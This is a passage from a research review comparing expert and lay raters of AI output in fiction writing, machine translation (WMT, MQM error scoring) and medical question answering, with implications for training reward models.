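Other evidence for a shared standard is weaker than it looks. Saakyan and colleagues asked 26 professional writers to mark original phrases in short passages, and reported agreement of 0.78 on a version of kappa that always sets chance agreement at 50%. This version avoids ordinary kappa's problem with rare labels, but the writers marked only about 7% of phrases as original. Two people who each marked 7% at random would agree on 0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 87% of phrases, and would score (0.87 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.74. Most of the agreement was therefore on phrases that neither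 writer marked as original.

The question about style tests the objection better, because readers could compare each excerpt with an original. A reader who marks down an imitation of Wallace for its long sentences is expressing a preference when judging quality but making a mistake when judging style. Under ordinary prompting, the general readers split almost evenly on style and barely agreed with each other, while the writers agreed fairly well. This suggests that the writers could detect stylistic differences that most general readers missed.

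Even here the writers may not have been judging style alone. Their answers about style and quality were strongly correlated (0.64) under ordinary prompting and much less so (0.39) after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that signs of AI writing had lowered both judgments. The general readers also did better than the first result implies. They chose the fine-tuned imitations 80% of the time, and the writers found those imitations closer to the originals.

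Another reason to take experts seriously doesn't require an objective standard. A rater who compares two stories can't see that an AI model uses the same phrases in hundreds of others. In the stories Ismayilzada and colleagues collected, the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. Someone who has read a lot of fiction is more likely to recognise such a phrase as stale. If general readers would also tire of it after fifty AI stories, the expert's judgment predicts their later taste better than their own first impression. Researchers could test this by giving general readers many AI stories over several weeks and checking whether their choices move towards the experts'.

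Experts can also fall short of their own standards. After learning that they had chosen AI excerpts, some of the writers lost confidence in their judgment, and one admitted to "looking primarily for just readability". In the blind test, the writers were judging which excerpt was better, not which was human, so choosing a good imitation wasn't a mistake in itself. But a writer who values originality and picks the easier text in a quick comparison has made an error they would recognise themselves.

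The objection therefore seems stronger for quality than for style. General readers probably miss some stylistic differences, but the experiments can't show how much of the disagreement about quality would disappear if these readers noticed them.

### Whose ratings should train a writing model

If the two groups are different audiences, a developer should recruit raters from the people who will read the model's output and avoid pooling audiences with different tastes, because the pooled result depends on how many raters come from each group. Under ordinary prompting, the trained writers chose the AI excerpts for quality 27% of the time and the general readers 57%. Pooled ratings would favour the human excerpts if writers supplied more than about a quarter of them. With the experiment's ratio of 3 writers to 19 general readers, 53% of the choices would favour AI.

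If general readers are instead missing something that they would come to care about, more of their ratings won't help, and the developer needs trained raters, who are expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid the writers $75 for every ten judgments of quality, and the general readers about $15 an hour. But a developer may not need many trained raters. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs, each paired with an expert's edited version. Their best model picked the preferred text 74% of the time on a benchmark drawn mostly from expert judgments, where most general-purpose AI models barely beat chance. Nine experienced writers then agreed with its choices between new texts 66% of the time. No general readers took part in that test, so a model trained this way might please writers but not the wider public.

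A developer who is unsure which account is right could ask experts whether a text matches a requested style or relies on stale phrases, and ask general readers which text they enjoyed more. Readers seem able to answer such questions separately. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) reports an experiment in which 67% of choices favoured the AI story as more enjoyable. How participants defined kitsch strongly affected which story they called kitschier, but had little effect on which one they enjoyed more. Participants who called the AI story kitschier enjoyed it more than the human story 29% of the time if they defined kitsch as bad art, and 80% of the time if they defined it by fluency. An instruction to pick the "better" story would leave raters to decide which of these judgments to give.

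The choice of raters may also matter less than the choice of training material. The fine-tuned models learned from an author's books, not from ratings of AI excerpts, and both groups preferred the models' writing to the trained writers' imitations.

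## Machine translation: crowd workers and professional translators

Expert judgment is easier to justify in translation than in fiction, because anyone who knows both languages can check a translation against the original. In 2018 and 2019, ratings given mostly by people who weren't translators supported claims that machines translated as well as humans. Most of these claims failed when researchers repeated the comparisons with professional translators as raters, but the original raters' lack of training only partly explains why.

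### Claims of human parity

The best-known claim of human parity in machine translation came from Microsoft in 2018, for a system that translated news from Chinese into English. Microsoft based the claim on scores from bilingual crowd workers, who rated single sentences from 0 to 100 without seeing the rest of the article. Their scores for the system and for a professional translation didn't differ significantly.

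More claims followed in 2019 from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where developers submit translations of the same texts for people to rate. A Facebook system appeared to match human translators when translating from German into English and from English into Russian, and to beat them from English into German. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) reports that crowd workers supplied about two-thirds of the ratings that year and machine translation researchers the rest.

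If parity means finding no significant difference, poor ratings make it easier to reach. Raters who overlook subtle errors give the two translations similar scores, and raters who answer erratically add noise that can hide a real difference.

### Re-tests with translators and other bilinguals

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) re-tested Microsoft's claim with two professional translators and three bilingual researchers who had no translation qualifications. For each Chinese sentence, raters saw the sentences before and after it and three English versions, by a human translator, Microsoft's system and Google Translate. They ranked the three versions, and Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into a quality score for each version.

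About half of Microsoft's test sentences had been translated into Chinese from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, which may have helped the machine. On these sentences, Microsoft's system scored slightly above the human translator, but the difference was not significant. On the 299 sentences originally written in Chinese, the professionals gave the human translation 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. The other bilinguals gave them 1.32 and 0.94, a difference that was not significant. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.25 between the professionals and 0.13 among the others.

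With only five raters, personal taste could explain some of this. The non-translators were also all native Chinese speakers, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker and may have judged the English differently for that reason.

Toral then retested the 2019 claims on about 300 sentences in each direction. The non-translators were native speakers of the target language with an advanced command of the source language. The table shows the share of rankings that favoured the human translation and the share that favoured Facebook's; the rest were ties.

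| Direction | Translators (human / machine) | Non-translators (human / machine) |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 36.9% / 34.9% | 36.7% / 42.3% |
| English to Russian | 42.3% / 34.4% | 45.5% / 35.8% |
| German to English | 46% / 34% and 57% / 35% | 19% / 66% |

The two groups clearly disagreed only on translations from German to English, where there were two translators (listed separately) and one non-translator. Even there, the result depended on which human translation they read, as the translators saw no significant difference between the machine's version and a second human translation, which WMT had used as its reference. From English to German, neither group had a significant preference, so Toral rejected the claim that the machine was better but did not reject the claim of parity.

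From English to Russian, both groups significantly preferred the human translation, so a lack of translation training can't explain why WMT had found parity. The rating format may have mattered more, since Toral's raters compared the translations side by side and could consult the whole source article, while WMT's raters scored one sentence at a time.

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, found that context can change professionals' judgments too. When professional translators compared single sentences for accuracy, they chose Microsoft's version 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%. When they compared whole articles, they chose Microsoft's 37.0% of the time and the human one 52.0%. The difference was significant only for whole articles. In one article, Microsoft's system translated the name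 of a Hong Kong event as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" and, one sentence later, as "2016 Python Cultural Festival".

### Scoring a translation by its errors

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to find errors instead of giving an overall score. The translators read each text in order and highlighted up to five errors in each segment, which was usually a sentence or two. They labelled each error by type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and by severity. This method was a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for describing translation errors.

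A major error adds 5 points to a segment's score, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds only 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25. Each segment's total is averaged over three translators, and lower scores are better. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. The weight is therefore a statistical compromise and does not measure how much worse translators consider a major error than a minor one.

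The "Python" sentence wasn't part of their data, but it can illustrate the arithmetic. Microsoft's version states that the festival "is held at Victoria Park from 12 to 14 July", although the Chinese gives no month. A translator might mark that clause as follows:

| Error | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Python" in the festival's name | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "July" added | Accuracy: addition | Major | 5 |
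| "is held" reads awkwardly | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **11** |

The human translator wrote "from 12th to the 14th", leaving out a "the", which might lose the translation 1 point. Someone who didn't check the Chinese could easily prefer the machine's smoother date.

Freitag and colleagues applied the scheme to ten translations of WMT's 2020 test set in each of two directions, English to German and Chinese to English. For each direction, six professionals marked errors. For comparison, crowd workers and a separate group of six professionals rated the same translations from 0 to 6. The table shows how six of the ten German translations ranked under each method and under WMT's original ratings.

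| German version | WMT ratings | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals marking errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (0.75) |
| Human translation A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 (0.91) |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 (1.41) |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 (2.02) |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 (2.25) |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 (2.48) |

Ten versions make 45 pairs. WMT's ratings and the error scores rank 29 pairs in the same order and 16 in the opposite order, so Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is (29 − 16)/45 ≈ 0.29. Freitag and colleagues report a negative correlation for Chinese-to-English translation. WMT's raters ranked one human translation last of the nine versions they scored, while the professionals who marked errors ranked it above every machine translation.

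Freitag and colleagues attribute these results largely to crowd workers, but WMT's German ratings came from researchers and translators. Those ratings were also sparse, with fewer than one usable rating for every two segments. Freitag and colleagues' own crowd workers did much better, with a tau of 0.82 against the error scores. From Chinese to English, their crowd's tau was only 0.20, while professionals using the same scale ranked the versions almost exactly as the error scores did. The professionals had the advantage of three ratings per segment instead of one, but the Chinese result is still fairly good evidence that expertise mattered.

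The human paraphrase is close to a set of conflict cases. Linguists made it by rewording an existing translation as much as they could while keeping the meaning, so it followed the English less literally. Both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine translation system, but the crowd workers ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. This is consistent with the idea that novices rely on surface features, though nobody asked these raters which translations they considered alike.

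### When software beat the human ratings

Developers also score translations with automatic metrics, programs that usually compare a translation with a human reference. Almost all the metrics Freitag and colleagues tested agreed with the professionals' error scores better than WMT's human ratings did. Even chrF, which counts matching strings of characters, reached a tau of about 0.8 on the seven German machine translations, compared with 0.33 for WMT's ratings.

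When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the German comparison, the metrics' average correlation with the error scores fell from 0.64 to 0.12. The metrics could rank machine translation systems, but they underrated the human translations, so the higher correlation doesn't mean that they scored translations the way translators do.

### Separating expertise from format

Freitag and colleagues had both crowd workers and professionals use the 0–6 scale, so we can roughly separate the effect of who the raters were from the effect of the task they were given. The ratios below compare the best machine translation's distance from a perfect score with the best human translation's. A ratio of 1 means the raters scored the two equally.

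| | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Chinese to English | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

By this measure, professionals using the simple scale already found most of the gap between human and machine translation for German, although Freitag and colleagues conclude that only error marking revealed a large gap. Replacing the crowd with professionals mattered more than changing the task for German, but for Chinese, changing the task mattered at least as much. The ratios are approximate because a step on a 0–6 scale isn't a fixed number of errors and different professionals did the two tasks.

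The two groups of professionals ranked the systems almost identically, but their scores for individual segments correlated at only about 0.5. The rankings average scores over a thousand segments, which hides much of this disagreement. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so similar system rankings are weak evidence that two ways of collecting ratings would produce similar training data.

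More recent experiments on English-to-Russian translation separate the two causes differently. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) gave in-house raters nearly the same task that WMT's raters had done in 2024: highlight errors, mark each as major or minor, then give a score from 0 to 100. The in-house raters were native Russian speakers with advanced English, and didn't need a translation degree or experience as translators. They marked an average of 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 for WMT's raters, and spent about two and a half minutes on each translation, while WMT's raters typically spent 34 seconds.

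People therefore don't need translation training to find many more errors than WMT's raters did. Time, care and more detailed instructions may account for much of the difference. Professional linguists found even more errors, 4.66 per segment, but they spent over six minutes on each translation and used a new scheme, RATE, so their result reflects time and format as well as expertise.

In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating expertise by having both professionals and raters without translation training use RATE. Both groups judged two translations of each of 300 English passages, chosen so that the translations differed. The researchers then checked how often each group's error scores favoured the same translation as a professional's.

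| Rater | Agreement with a professional |
|---|---|
| Another professional | 75.3% |
| Untrained, seeing both translations | 68.0% |
| Untrained, seeing one at a time | 65.0% |
| WMT rater | 42.7% |

Experts did about 7 points better than untrained raters when both groups saw the translations together. Showing untrained raters both translations improved their results by 3 points, which could be chance with only 300 passages. WMT's figure looks worse than guessing but probably isn't, because raters who mark few errors often give two translations equal scores, which can't match a professional's preference for one of them.

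An AI evaluator that combined three models agreed with the professionals 69.3% of the time, about as often as the untrained raters. It also located errors at least as well as another professional, at about a twentieth of the cost. A developer who can't afford professionals may therefore gain little by hiring untrained bilinguals instead of using AI, at least for this language pair.

### Error types as a ready-made grouping

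MQM gives raters an expert grouping of errors. Without it, a bilingual reader might divide translations into those that sound natural and those that don't. With the MQM form, the same reader has to decide whether an odd phrase changes the meaning, breaks a grammatical rule or merely reads awkwardly. This directs attention to distinctions that matter to translators. Similarly, majority-culture anglers in Wisconsin grouped fish by habitat once researchers asked them to.

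The resulting labels are poor evidence of how raters would group errors without the form. Freitag and colleagues also told raters that when errors of equal severity overlapped, they had to choose the first matching type on a list that put accuracy before fluency. The professionals still used the types differently, with one often choosing "awkward" and another hardly using it.

Experts also disagree about which grouping to impose. Popov and colleagues argue that MQM's standard list, with 36 subcategories, is too long and sometimes misplaces errors, for example by treating an unjustified euphemism as a mistranslation instead of a matter of style. Their own scheme, which has ten main types, counts a wrong technical term as a mistranslation, while Freitag and colleagues put terminology in its own category. Two translators trained on different schemes could therefore find the same error and group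 it differently.

Error types have little direct effect on the score. The formula used by Freitag and colleagues depends only on severity, except for minor punctuation errors and garbled segments. If naming types improves ratings, it probably does so by changing what raters look for. Their experiment can't confirm this because it introduced highlighting, types and severities together. The in-house Russian raters found many errors without naming any types, which suggests that highlighting alone can make a rater read closely.

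### WMT in 2025 and 2026

WMT has since adopted error marking, but mostly without error types. For most language pairs in 2025, raters highlighted major and minor errors and then gave a score from 0 to 100 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Raters used the full MQM scheme for only two pairs, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese.

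The 2025 raters had very different backgrounds. Professional translators rated Korean and Estonian, university staff and students rated Czech, and paid crowd workers with good records rated languages including Russian and Egyptian Arabic. The Arabic raters spent 40 seconds on a segment and their scores correlated at 0.96, while Microsoft's translators and linguists spent 96 seconds on a Chinese segment and their scores correlated at 0.23. The Arabic translation systems varied far more in quality, with average scores from 77 down to about 1, so the raters could agree without noticing subtle errors.

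Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of 16. Better systems are the obvious explanation for the change since 2020. The professional linguists in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* had already rated two machine translations above the human one for accuracy. They still rated the human translation highest for fluency, at 87.1 against 84.1 for the best machine translation, so a single score would have hidden the split between accuracy and fluency.

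The ratings also suggest that training had inflated one system's scores on automatic metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on the automatic metrics in all but one of the language pairs, but people usually ranked it lower. Its developers had used two metrics as training signals, and closely related metrics contributed to the automatic ranking.

However, the human ratings also had faults. A machine translation researcher with translation experience re-examined some of the Serbian ratings and found that the paid crowd workers who made them had failed to flag words that don't exist in Serbian and had marked correct passages as errors. When a translation used the Latin alphabet instead of the requested Cyrillic, some raters marked every word wrong and didn't look for other mistakes. Using the wrong alphabet is a genuine failure, though the alphabet is a surface feature, and the raters' scores for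 it ranged from 10 to 90.

The researcher then re-rated nine translations of 40 documents and marked passages that were exceptionally idiomatic. GemTrans, a system from the middle of the official ranking, had the most idiomatic wording, at 5.7% of its words compared with 4.2% for the human translation, but it also had many grammatical errors. These ratings rest on one person's judgment. A scheme that only subtracts points can't credit GemTrans for its better passages.

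For its next round, WMT (2026) planned a contrastive evaluation, in which raters compare several translations, and expected to have no human translation for many language pairs. It also planned to have people rate every submitted system except obviously broken ones, instead of using automatic metrics to decide which systems people would see. *In the Blind* (2026), which analyses the released ratings, counts 561,481 highlighted errors across 48 systems, divided almost evenly between major and minor. None of the errors is labelled by type, so WMT now relies on raters to find errors and judge their severity, but doesn't record how raters would group them.

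Literary translation remains difficult for this method to assess. Literary texts received the highest scores in 2025, and Kocmi and colleagues warn that error marking may reward a translation that contains no mistakes but loses the author's voice. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) combines error marking by professional translators with pairwise choices, made separately for accuracy, fluency, and style and terminology. Using both methods is sensible because experts' answers can depend on the question. For example, clinicians' pairwise choices can diverge from their own safety scores.

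## Medical answers: laypeople and clinicians

Patients know whether they understood a medical answer, and clinicians know whether following it would be safe. Researchers often put these two questions to different people, which makes it hard to tell whether the groups disagreed or answered different questions.

### Ten laypeople and five physicians

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three AI models each answer 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The experts were five licensed physicians, mostly still in specialist training. The novices were ten laypeople, averaging about 25 years old, who all had a degree or were studying for one. Everyone rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

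| | Raters | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Appropriate urgency | Physicians | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Logical consistency | Physicians | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | Physicians | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Trustworthiness | Laypeople | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
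| Ease of understanding | Laypeople | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Actionability (clear steps to take) | Laypeople | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

How well each group separated the three models depended a lot on the criterion. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the physicians separated the models, while the laypeople rated all three favourably with little separation. This fits the laypeople's ratings of trustworthiness, where the averages differ by only 0.15, but it fits their ratings of actionability less well. Those averages differ by 0.71, more than the physicians' do for accuracy, and put the models in the same order. The physicians saw almost no difference in logical consistency.

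The two groups had no question in common, with only the physicians judging accuracy and only the laypeople judging clarity. The closest match is between the laypeople's trustworthiness ratings and the physicians' accuracy ratings, but the instructions defined trustworthiness as whether an answer sounds "reliable and believable". A false answer can sound believable, so a layperson who rated one as trustworthy hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

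### What the correlations can support

Afolabi and colleagues also checked, for each model's 30 answers, whether the ones that physicians rated highly were the ones that laypeople rated highly. These are the correlations with the physicians' accuracy ratings:

| Laypeople's rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Ease of understanding | −0.37 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
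| Actionability | −0.19 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Laypeople may have been no better at telling when to trust Gemini than when to trust ChatGPT, because the difference between the correlations (0.47 for Gemini and 0.03 for ChatGPT) could be chance. With only 30 answers, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.14 to 0.71 for Gemini and from about −0.33 to 0.39 for ChatGPT. The correlations between trustworthiness and potential harm were −0.34, −0.01 and −0.14. All three have the expected sign, with people trusting the less harmful answers slightly more, but none is statistically significant.

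Eight of the study's 45 correlations between lay and physician ratings are significant at the usual 5% level. We would expect about two if none of the relationships were real, so some of the eight may be genuine. None would remain significant after a strict correction for running 45 tests.

Noise in the ratings also limits how high the correlations could go. The reliability of the panels' average scores was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the laypeople, on a scale where 1 means no noise. A standard approximation gives

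$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.50} \approx 0.5\,r_{\text{true}}$$

So even if the two groups' underlying judgments matched perfectly, we should expect a correlation of only about 0.5, which makes low correlations here weak evidence of disagreement.

All nine correlations between a lay rating and the physicians' ratings of logical consistency are positive and average 0.29, whereas the nine with accuracy average 0.03. A reader can notice that an answer contradicts itself without knowing any medicine, but can't spot a wrong fact that way. The pattern is suggestive, but the nine correlations aren't independent because they reuse the same ratings, and nobody predicted the pattern in advance.

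The negative correlation for ChatGPT may also reflect a real tradeoff between completeness and ease of understanding. Laypeople tended to find its answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate (−0.37) or more complete (−0.38). If fuller answers are harder to read, training a model only on ease of understanding could make it leave things out.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, also asked the two groups different questions. Thirty laypeople rated their satisfaction with replies to patients' messages, and six clinicians rated the replies' quality and empathy. They report that the ratings didn't always match, because satisfaction with AI replies was highest in cardiology and quality was highest in endocrinology. But satisfaction was 4.09 in cardiology and 4.00 in endocrinology, with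 standard errors of 0.14 and 0.19, so this mismatch could easily be due to chance.

### When both groups answer the same question

Patients' and specialists' judgments can look very similar when researchers ask both groups the same thing. *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) used 80 questions collected from German patient organisations for lupus and three related diseases. Twenty patients and five rheumatologists ranked answers from three AI models and Google's AI-written search summary. Each patient judged only the answers about their own disease.

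| | Patients | Rheumatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first | 59% | 63% |
| Ranked Google's summary last | 55% | 57% |

Some of the agreement on last place was automatic, because Google gave no summary for 8 of the 80 questions and the researchers counted it as last on each of them. On the other 72, both groups still put Google last about half the time, twice what chance would produce.

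These totals don't show that the groups chose the same answers. If patients put Gemini first 59% of the time and rheumatologists 63%, a patient and a rheumatologist rating the same question might both put it first anywhere from 22% to 59% of the time. Raters within each group also agreed poorly about individual answers. The reliability of a single rheumatologist's ratings was only 0.11.

The answers were also mostly correct. On a scale where 1 is excellent and 5 inadequate, the rheumatologists' average ratings for correctness ran from 1.23 to 1.98. There were probably few conflict cases, in which the more appealing answer was medically worse, so the study provides little evidence of how patients would handle them. These patients weren't typical novices either. They had lived with their disease for a median of about four and a half years, and 85% reported being good at finding and using health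 information online.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, found similar agreement on mental health answers. They showed 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists answers to real questions, some by therapists and some by AI, and didn't mention AI until the ratings were finished. Both groups rated the AI answers as clearer, more supportive and more respectful. But the researchers had checked that no answer was harmful, so the study didn't test whether the groups would agree about unsafe answers. They also asked only the therapists whether each answer was professionally acceptable. Despite their ratings, the therapists were reluctant to recommend AI for anything beyond general information.

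The studies reviewed in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* fit this pattern. With one exception, raters tended to find AI replies at least as empathetic as physicians', whether the raters were patients, clinicians or third parties. Medical training doesn't seem to have much effect on how people judge a reply's manner.

### Whether laypeople notice bad advice

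*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) came closer to testing laypeople on accuracy. Four physicians judged 150 answers that GPT-3, an early language model, gave to questions from a website where doctors answer the public. The researchers classed 44% of the answers as low accuracy based on the physicians' judgments. In the main experiment, 96 laypeople rated some of the AI answers alongside doctors' answers, without knowing the source of each.

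| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Laypeople trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. This is worrying, but the "low accuracy" label was broad enough to include an answer that one physician called accurate and the other three rated "maybe". The doctors' answers were also a weak standard for comparison, because they were sometimes garbled and readers found them harder to understand.

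Physicians also had trouble telling the AI's answers from the doctors'. Six other physicians rated the answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness. Three physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower on both. Different people did the blind and open ratings, so knowing the source may not explain the whole gap.

Laypeople did better in a more recent experiment. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 short chatbot exchanges on familiar problems, ten of which contained accurate advice.

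| Inaccurate advice about | Called it accurate | Neutral | Called it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | 36% | 23% | 42% |
| Chest pain | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Rash | 22% | 20% | 58% |
| Child with high fever | 17% | 11% | 71% |
| Heartburn | 11% | 12% | 77% |

Many individuals accepted bad advice, but in all five cases more people rejected it than accepted it. In all ten accurate exchanges, more people accepted the advice than rejected it, so a majority vote that ignored neutral answers would have been right every time. The opposite happens with conflict cases in the numerical model, where most novices make the same error and pooling their answers makes it worse.

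The result probably overstates how well laypeople spot errors. An AI tool wrote the errors on request, which may have made them easier to spot than a model's ordinary mistakes. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which advice was accurate without asking a clinician. The two hardest cases, chest pain and headache with disturbed vision, involved symptoms that can signal an emergency.

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* reports that the format of false medical information can change how credible people find it, and that experience with technology doesn't protect them.

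### One answer under both sets of criteria

Shekar and colleagues include among their examples the question "Will getting lung reduction surgery fix my subcutaneous emphysema?" The AI replied that the surgery might improve the condition, "but this is not guaranteed".

The doctor's reply began with "No". Subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin, usually from a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a tube that drains the air around the lung so the lung can expand again. Lung reduction surgery removes damaged tissue in people with pulmonary emphysema, a different disease. A layperson might group the two conditions by their shared name, while a clinician would separate them by cause.

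The table applies the criteria that Afolabi and colleagues used to the AI's answer. The judgments are illustrative, and no panel gave them.

| | Likely judgment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Laypeople** | | |
| Ease of understanding | High | One short sentence in plain words |
| Trustworthiness | Fairly high | It addresses the question and admits uncertainty |
| Actionability | Low | It doesn't tell the person what to do |
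| **Physicians** | | |
| Logical consistency | High | Nothing in it contradicts anything else |
| Medical accuracy | Low | The surgery doesn't treat this condition |
| Completeness | Low | It doesn't mention a collapsed lung or the usual treatment |
| Appropriate urgency | Low | A collapsed lung can need prompt care |
| Potential harm | Moderate to high | The person might wait for an operation that wouldn't help |

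The layperson's ratings for ease and actionability are sound, and a patient is arguably a better judge of these than a physician. A physician who has used the word "pneumothorax" for twenty years may not notice that it confuses other people. Patients can also judge whether an answer is respectful and addresses what they asked, but they can't tell whether it is medically correct.

Trustworthiness is the risky criterion because laypeople may judge accuracy from tone when they rate it. The phrase "not guaranteed" sounds like honest caution, but it leaves the reader thinking the surgery is a reasonable option.

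Omissions are probably even harder for laypeople to catch than errors, because there is no text to question. Someone who calls an answer incomplete may also not have noticed the right gap. In an example from *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a clinician and an AI judge both rated an answer as incomplete but would have rewritten it differently. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the AI judge listed missing safety advice and conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

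### When clinicians' choices differ from their scores

Clinicians have the medical knowledge that laypeople lack, but how they are asked to judge answers still matters. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studied ratings from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians evaluate medical AI. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blinded choices between pairs of answers and gave over 376,000 scores on separate criteria. The scores ran from −2 to +2, and a negative score meant that the answer could mislead or harm.

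For about 5,168 comparisons, the researchers could check each clinician's choice against the scores the same clinician had given both answers.

| | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When a clinician scored the two answers differently, they chose the less harmful one about 93% of the time and the more accurate one about 97% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, emphasising that the chosen answer was no safer in 46.0% of comparisons and no more accurate in 39.0%. But most of those cases are ties, and many ties may be between two perfectly safe answers.

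The true rate of contradiction could be higher, because clinicians may have adjusted their scores to fit their choices. They also agreed less with each other about accuracy than about several other criteria, so one clinician's accuracy score isn't a reliable standard.

A better argument against relying on choices is that they can't show when both answers are bad. A rater who has to pick between two dangerous answers still makes one the winner. In the MOOVE data, answers about ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) failed on accuracy 86.9% of the time. A model could win most of its comparisons on those cases and still be unsafe to use. Reward models trained only on choices have the same limitation, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores.

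This may also explain why the models that clinicians preferred weren't always the safest. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in second place. The models didn't all answer the same cases, so one that received harder cases could often win but also often fail. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare the models directly.

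### What clinicians seemed to favour

Clinicians tended to choose the longer answer. To compare length with other influences, Elhassan and colleagues measured how well three sets of features predicted the choices. They used a pseudo-R², where 0 means no better than guessing and higher values mean better predictions.

| Features | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
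| Refusing, or telling the person to seek care | 0.0002 |
| All of them together | 0.731 |

They call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features and conclude that these slightly outweigh safety. But judging completeness takes clinical knowledge, such as knowing when a warning sign is missing. Most of what predicts the choices is also common to the surface features and the safety features (accuracy and harmlessness), because the safer answers tended to be clearer, longer or more complete. The surface features add only about 0.18 to what the safety features predict, and the safety features add about 0.14 to what the surface features predict.

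Refusals and advice to seek care predicted almost nothing, but they were rare, so this doesn't show that clinicians are indifferent to caution.

Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a clinician's choice between two answers when that clinician scored the chosen answer lower on harmlessness or accuracy. This would reverse at most about 6% of the choices in the comparisons above. Reversing choices this way changed the models' ranking, but it can't help when both answers are unsafe.

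### The reasons clinicians gave

In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a platform where clinicians enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models, pick one and are invited to explain their choice. By November 2025 they had collected 1,571 preferences, 153 of which came with a reason. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy, and about a tenth references. Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that clinicians cited clarity more often than accuracy, but in their detailed results accuracy ranks second, after depth and detail.

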